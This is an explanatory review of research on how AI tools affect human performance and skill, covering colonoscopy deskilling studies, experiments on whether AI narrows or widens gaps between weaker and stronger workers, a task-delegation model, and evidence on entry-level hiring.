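During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that points out possible growths during the examination. Doctors had it on some dates but not on others. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues that looked only at examinations without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months afterwards. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.6 to 10.5.

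Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so if the tool caused the fall, long experience did not protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after using AI.

But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the tool, so a change of season or patients could also explain the drop in detection. Zhou notes that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. It is also unclear whether the later patients were randomly assigned to examinations with or without AI. However, more of the later patients were men, in whom doctors found adenomas more often, so this difference should have raised the detection rate slightly rather than lowered it.

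In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had a similar tool, while they used it and after they lost it. The table shows the share of 5,013 examinations in which they found a polyp (a growth, not always an adenoma) of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
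|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors clearly found polyps more often with AI. They were already finding polyps more often than the experienced doctors, so AI widened the measured gap from 3.6 to 12.8 percentage points. Experience is a poor measure of baseline ability here. Inexperienced doctors may have looked more carefully or overestimated polyp size, and the two groups also saw somewhat different patients.

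After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate without the tool differed clearly from its rate before AI. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from 24 per cent lower odds of finding a polyp to 12 per cent higher. The adjusted fall in Poland was 31 per cent, which is outside that range, but the two studies counted different growths. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' unaided detection suffered because they were still using AI in other examinations, and that the effect may fade when doctors stop using it.

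The Norwegian results can't rule out a loss of skill among beginners. The inexperienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last stages, and similar doctors who never used AI might have improved more. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage.

Doctors can also carry over an AI's mistakes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment by Vicente and colleagues in which trainees practised diagnosis with an AI that was usually right but always wrong about one type of case. When the trainees later worked alone, they got 26 per cent of those cases wrong, compared with 1 per cent among people who had practised without AI. They did slightly better than the others on the cases where the AI had been right, so an average over all the cases would have hidden that they had learned the AI's error.

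## Why the experiments disagree about who benefits

AI helped weaker performers most in some experiments and stronger performers in others. The average effect also varies widely, even within one occupation. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined 16 estimates for programmers and found an average productivity gain of 0.33 standard deviations, but the true effect varied between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.47. If those effects follow a bell curve, AI lowers programmers' productivity in about a quarter of settings.

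| Task | AI | Who gained more with AI | What remained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office writing | GPT-3.5 | Weaker writers, in quality | Not tested |
| Business problem, Argentina | GPT-4.1 | Less educated people | Small gain for the less educated, perhaps from memory |
| Customer support | Tool built on GPT-3 | Weaker and newer agents | Shorter chats in outages, not split by skill |
| New product, BCG | GPT-4 | Unclear | Not tested |
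| Misleading case, BCG | GPT-4 | Accuracy fell on average, not split by skill | Not tested |
| Data science, BCG | GPT-4 | Beginners in statistics, no clear difference elsewhere | No more knowledge than the control group |
| Coding at Microsoft | GitHub Copilot | Junior and newer staff | Not tested |
| Learning a code library | GPT-4o | No clear gain in speed | Quiz scores 0.74 SD lower |
| Running a business, Kenya | GPT-4 | Stronger owners | Not tested |
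| Debating | ChatGPT | Stronger students | Not tested |
| Sales calls | Custom chatbot | Stronger agents | Not tested |
| Choosing chess moves | Chess engines | Lower-rated players | Not tested |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B | People who were weaker alone | Not tested |
| Patent drafting | Google's InFlow | Junior lawyers | Seniors 0.45 SD better at corrections, juniors no better (24 juniors tested) |
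| School maths, open chatbot | GPT-4 | No clear difference | Exam scores 0.20 SD lower, possibly by chance |
| Colonoscopy, Norway | Image-recognition tool | Inexperienced doctors, who already found more | No clear change |

Only seven of the 16 cases include a test without AI, so most of the disagreement is about assisted performance.

### Simple and complex tasks

A common explanation is that AI helps novices with simple tasks and experts with complex ones. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, tested this idea by reviewing trials. They called a task complex if it met at least three of four conditions:

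- It requires specialised knowledge.
- It has no clear standard of success.
- Its parts depend on one another, so one failure can ruin the whole.
- It requires a lot of background information or experience.

They concluded that novices tend to gain more on simple tasks and that the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. Counting the verdicts in their tables of controlled and field experiments shows a less clear pattern.

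| Tasks | Gap narrowed | Mixed | Gap widened | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Complex | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Among the studies with a verdict, AI narrowed the gap in seven of ten with simple tasks and four of six with complex ones, which is almost the same share. One of those four is the BCG product task, although its published figures don't establish any narrowing. The shares also depend on how the debating competition is classified. The review's table lists debating as simple, but its text uses it to illustrate what happens as tasks grow more complex. Moving it to the complex group would change the shares to seven of nine for simple tasks and four of seven for complex ones.

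Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues think ambiguity matters more than complexity. In a trial with 127 law students, AI improved performance most on the most complex assignment, which had a clear structure. On a more ambiguous assignment, results varied more and some strong students did worse with AI. So ambiguity may make the benefits of AI less predictable, but it doesn't always favour stronger performers.

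### What people can hand over to the AI

Free choice of problem doesn't explain the pattern either. The gap also widened for debaters and sales agents, who, unlike the Kenyan owners, didn't choose their problems. Among Microsoft's developers, who worked on their ordinary projects, junior staff gained more.

How researchers measure skill probably affects the size of the results more than their direction. When they sort people by one early score, regression to the mean can exaggerate how much AI narrows the gap. But AI also narrowed gaps between groups defined by schooling, hire date or years in practice, which don't have this problem. These groupings don't always match skill, though, and among the Norwegian doctors the inexperienced group started ahead.

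The need to check or adapt the AI's output fits the table better. Writers, support agents and chess players could use the output unchanged, while debaters and shopkeepers could not. Patent drafting also fits, even though lawyers are supposed to check what the tool writes, because the graders scored the draft itself, and a junior lawyer can hand in a good draft without being able to judge it.

Handing work to an AI helps weak performers only if the AI does it well. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and Moon in which 349 Korean undergraduates used GPT-3.5. Their average maths scores fell, and weaker students lost most because they couldn't recognise wrong answers. Who benefits also depends on the AI's role. In an advertising experiment by Chen and Chan, experts produced worse copy when the AI drafted it for them. When the AI only gave feedback, it helped non-experts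 without harming the experts.

The model version alone can't explain the disagreement, since GPT-3.5 helped weaker writers most but harmed weaker maths students most. Who benefits seems to depend on how good the AI is at each part of a job compared with each worker. But this explanation is based on results already known, and only three cases in the table clearly show stronger performers gaining more at work or in competition.

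### Doing a task or delegating it

Benzell and Myers turn this idea into a mathematical model. Each worker either does a task alone or delegates it to the AI, whichever gives the better result. If a job consists of one task, then:

output = the larger of the worker's skill and the AI's skill

Take two workers with skills of 3 and 8.

| AI's skill | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Gap |
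|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

An AI at level 6 helps only the weaker worker, much as the support tool did almost nothing for the best agents. An AI at level 9 helps both workers, and the gap between them disappears because they hand in the same work.

Most jobs also include something the AI can't do. Suppose a lawyer drafts documents, which the AI can do, and negotiates with clients, which it can't. The weaker lawyer has a skill of 3 at both tasks and the stronger lawyer 8 at both. A good draft is worth more in the hands of a good negotiator, so the model multiplies the two results and takes the square root:

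total output = √(drafting × negotiating)

| AI's drafting skill | Weaker lawyer's output | Stronger lawyer's output | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 2.67 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 1.89 |
| 8 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 1.63 |
| 9 | 5.2 | 8.5 | 3.3 | 1.63 |
| 32 | 9.8 | 16.0 | 6.2 | 1.63 |

Until the AI's skill reaches 8, only the weaker lawyer delegates, and the gap shrinks. After that, both delegate, and each further improvement adds more to the better negotiator's output, so the gap grows again. It passes its original size once the AI's skill reaches about 21.

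The ratio between the two lawyers' outputs falls to 1.63 and stays there, so AI eventually widens the gap in units of output but not in percentage terms. The widening also depends on how the tasks are combined into total output. If total output were the sum of the two results, the gap would fall from 10 to 5 and not grow again.

The pattern changes when people are good at different things. Suppose one lawyer scores 9 at drafting and 4 at negotiating, for an overall output of 6, while another scores 2 and 8, for an overall output of 4. An AI that drafts at a level of 8 leaves the first lawyer's output at 6 and raises the second's to 8. The second lawyer is now ahead, but the gap is still 2, so a study that measured only the spread of output would find no effect. An AI that could negotiate at a level of 6 but couldn't draft would raise only the first lawyer's output, to 7.3, and widen the gap.

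Benzell and Myers therefore measured how closely different skills are correlated. Among 1,618 Americans, SAT maths and verbal scores had a correlation of 0.61, and the correlation was positive in every industry and occupation they examined. If people who are weak at one mental task tend to be weak at others, an AI that beats weak workers but not the best should narrow the gaps between workers, as most early experiments found.

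Within a firm, the correlation between workers' abilities at different tasks may be negative. A firm that hires people of similar overall ability will employ some who are excellent at one task and mediocre at another, because people excellent at both can get jobs at better firms. The same AI could then narrow gaps in the general population and widen them within the firm. Benzell and Myers derive this from a model in which workers sort perfectly into firms by output. Imperfect sorting would weaken the effect.

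The delegation model assumes that workers know how good the AI is, so nobody in it does worse with AI. But the weaker Kenyan owners and the consultants with the misleading case did worse. The model also leaves out differences in how well people work with AI. Few experiments measure how good people or the AI are at each part of a job, so the model is easier to use for explaining results than for predicting them.

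### What changes with stronger models

By late 2026 AI models are far stronger than GPT-4, and the delegation model gives a reason not to assume that the older pattern continues. In the first example, the stronger worker gains nothing from an AI at 6 and something from an AI at 9. So the finding that top performers gain little is probably out of date wherever AI now does the task better than they do. In the 2026 version of their paper, Benzell and Myers report that in many of the cases they studied, inequality first falls and then rises as the technology improves. How soon it rises, if at all, depends on what AI still can't do in a given job.

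Two experiments varied the strength of the AI. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned 300 professional translators to use one of 13 language models or no AI. Everyone first translated a text alone, and Merali used their times to split them into slow and fast groups. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, task time fell by 21.1 per cent among slow translators and 4.9 per cent among fast ones.

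That result suggests that stronger models narrow the gap further, though the contrast between the two groups is smaller than it looks. Both percentages appear to be relative to the average time of all translators. The published regression implies that slow translators cut their own time by roughly 13 per cent and fast ones by roughly 9 per cent, and the figure for fast translators could be due to chance. Slow translators still saved over a minute more per text than fast ones for each tenfold increase, and regression to the mean can't explain that difference because Merali assigned the models at random.

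In a second experiment, Merali (2025, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*) gave 13 models to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. On analysis and writing tasks, the grade for the models' own work rose by about half a point out of 7 for each tenfold increase in computing power, and the best models scored above 6. People without AI averaged 3.5, and those with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they used, so they improved the weakest models' work and made the strongest models' work worse.

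The delegation model predicts that people with the best models would have handed in work graded above 6. They had a reason to, since a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay. They may have fallen short because they left out information the model needed, as many people did when they put multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, or because they preferred their own edits. Either way, a stronger model can't equalise the quality of people's work if they don't carry its improvements into what they hand in. This doesn't happen on every task, since stronger models did raise translators' grades. Merali also limited participants to a chat window with few tools, whereas current agents can carry out whole projects and leave people fewer chances to intervene.

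### From one task to the whole labour market

In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger presents an argument, developed with Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum, that incomes could become less equal even if AI always helped weaker workers most at a given task. The experiments give everyone the same task, but people in different jobs do different tasks, and AI helps with some much more than others.

Suppose two analysts produce work worth 10 and 14 an hour, and two care workers produce work worth 5 and 6. AI raises the analysts' output to 16 and 17 but doesn't change the care workers' output. The gap between the two analysts shrinks from 4 to 1, but the gap between the average analyst and the average care worker grows from 6.5 to 11. An experiment on analysts alone would show AI reducing inequality.

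The same can happen within a profession. A junior lawyer drafts memos while a partner looks after clients, and AI is better at drafting memos than at looking after clients. In an experiment where both write a memo, the junior may gain more from AI, while the firm may conclude that it needs fewer juniors. Trials that give people an AI tool can't measure this effect, because all the participants keep their jobs.

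Lichtinger cites two studies of hiring. In the first, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may have had other reasons to hire fewer juniors.

The second study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), used payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, after adjustment for changes at each firm. Employment of experienced workers was stable.

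The team revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2026. A Chinese summary by 冷眸 (2026), *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, reports that a simpler measure of the gap for young workers grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. The researchers do not present this as the causal effect of AI. The gap shrinks when they adjust for education, part of the trend began before generative AI was widespread, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in some national surveys.

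Other evidence weakens the case that AI has reduced entry-level hiring. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) cites research suggesting that remote work, which makes new staff harder to train and supervise, explains most of the American slowdown in youth hiring. In Denmark, early-career employment also fell in occupations exposed to AI, but the firms that adopted chatbots did not account for the decline. An Australian government report found that entry-level employment had mostly held up.

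*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates from June to August 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. This finding doesn't directly contradict the payroll results, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take another kind of job and not count as unemployed. But it is hard to reconcile with a general collapse in opportunities for graduates.

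AI could also make it easier to enter well-paid occupations. If a job requires less expertise, more people can do it, and competition may hold down the pay of people already in it. In Althoff and Reichardt's (2026) model of the whole economy, AI narrows wage inequality, mainly by simplifying tasks so that they require less expertise. Lichtinger and Hosseini also find that lower entry barriers narrow wage gaps, but that the productivity gains they predict widen those gaps, so the net effect is uncertain. Even if wages became more equal, incomes might not. Leigh argues that when AI takes over people's work, more income goes to owners of capital, who are already richer.

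### Who uses AI at all

A tool can also widen a gap if far more strong workers than weak ones use it, even when each weak user gains more. But strong workers don't always use AI more. On GitHub, newcomers relied on AI for more of their code than experienced programmers did, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that less experienced developers also took up Copilot more readily in the company trials. On Lichess, however, stronger players were more likely to have an engine review their losses.

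Opportunities to use AI at work differ as well. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review estimates that 5.5 per cent of jobs in high-income countries are in the group most exposed to AI, compared with 0.4 per cent in low-income countries. In high-income countries the share is 8.5 per cent for women and 3.9 per cent for men. Exposure means only that AI could do much of the work. It doesn't show whether anyone uses AI, or whether the worker gains from it or loses the job.

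*Workers using AI are seeing major benefits* (Revell, 2026) reports that regular AI users in the American Job Quality Study said they worked faster and found creative solutions, with a stark gap in who benefited most. The survey recorded workers' perceptions, which can be wrong, as when METR's developers felt that AI sped them up although they were slower with it.

Measured gains at work can be narrower than survey answers suggest. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a trial of Microsoft's office assistant with 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email but produced no more documents. The trial didn't compare strong and weak workers, so it can't confirm or refute the gap that people report in surveys.
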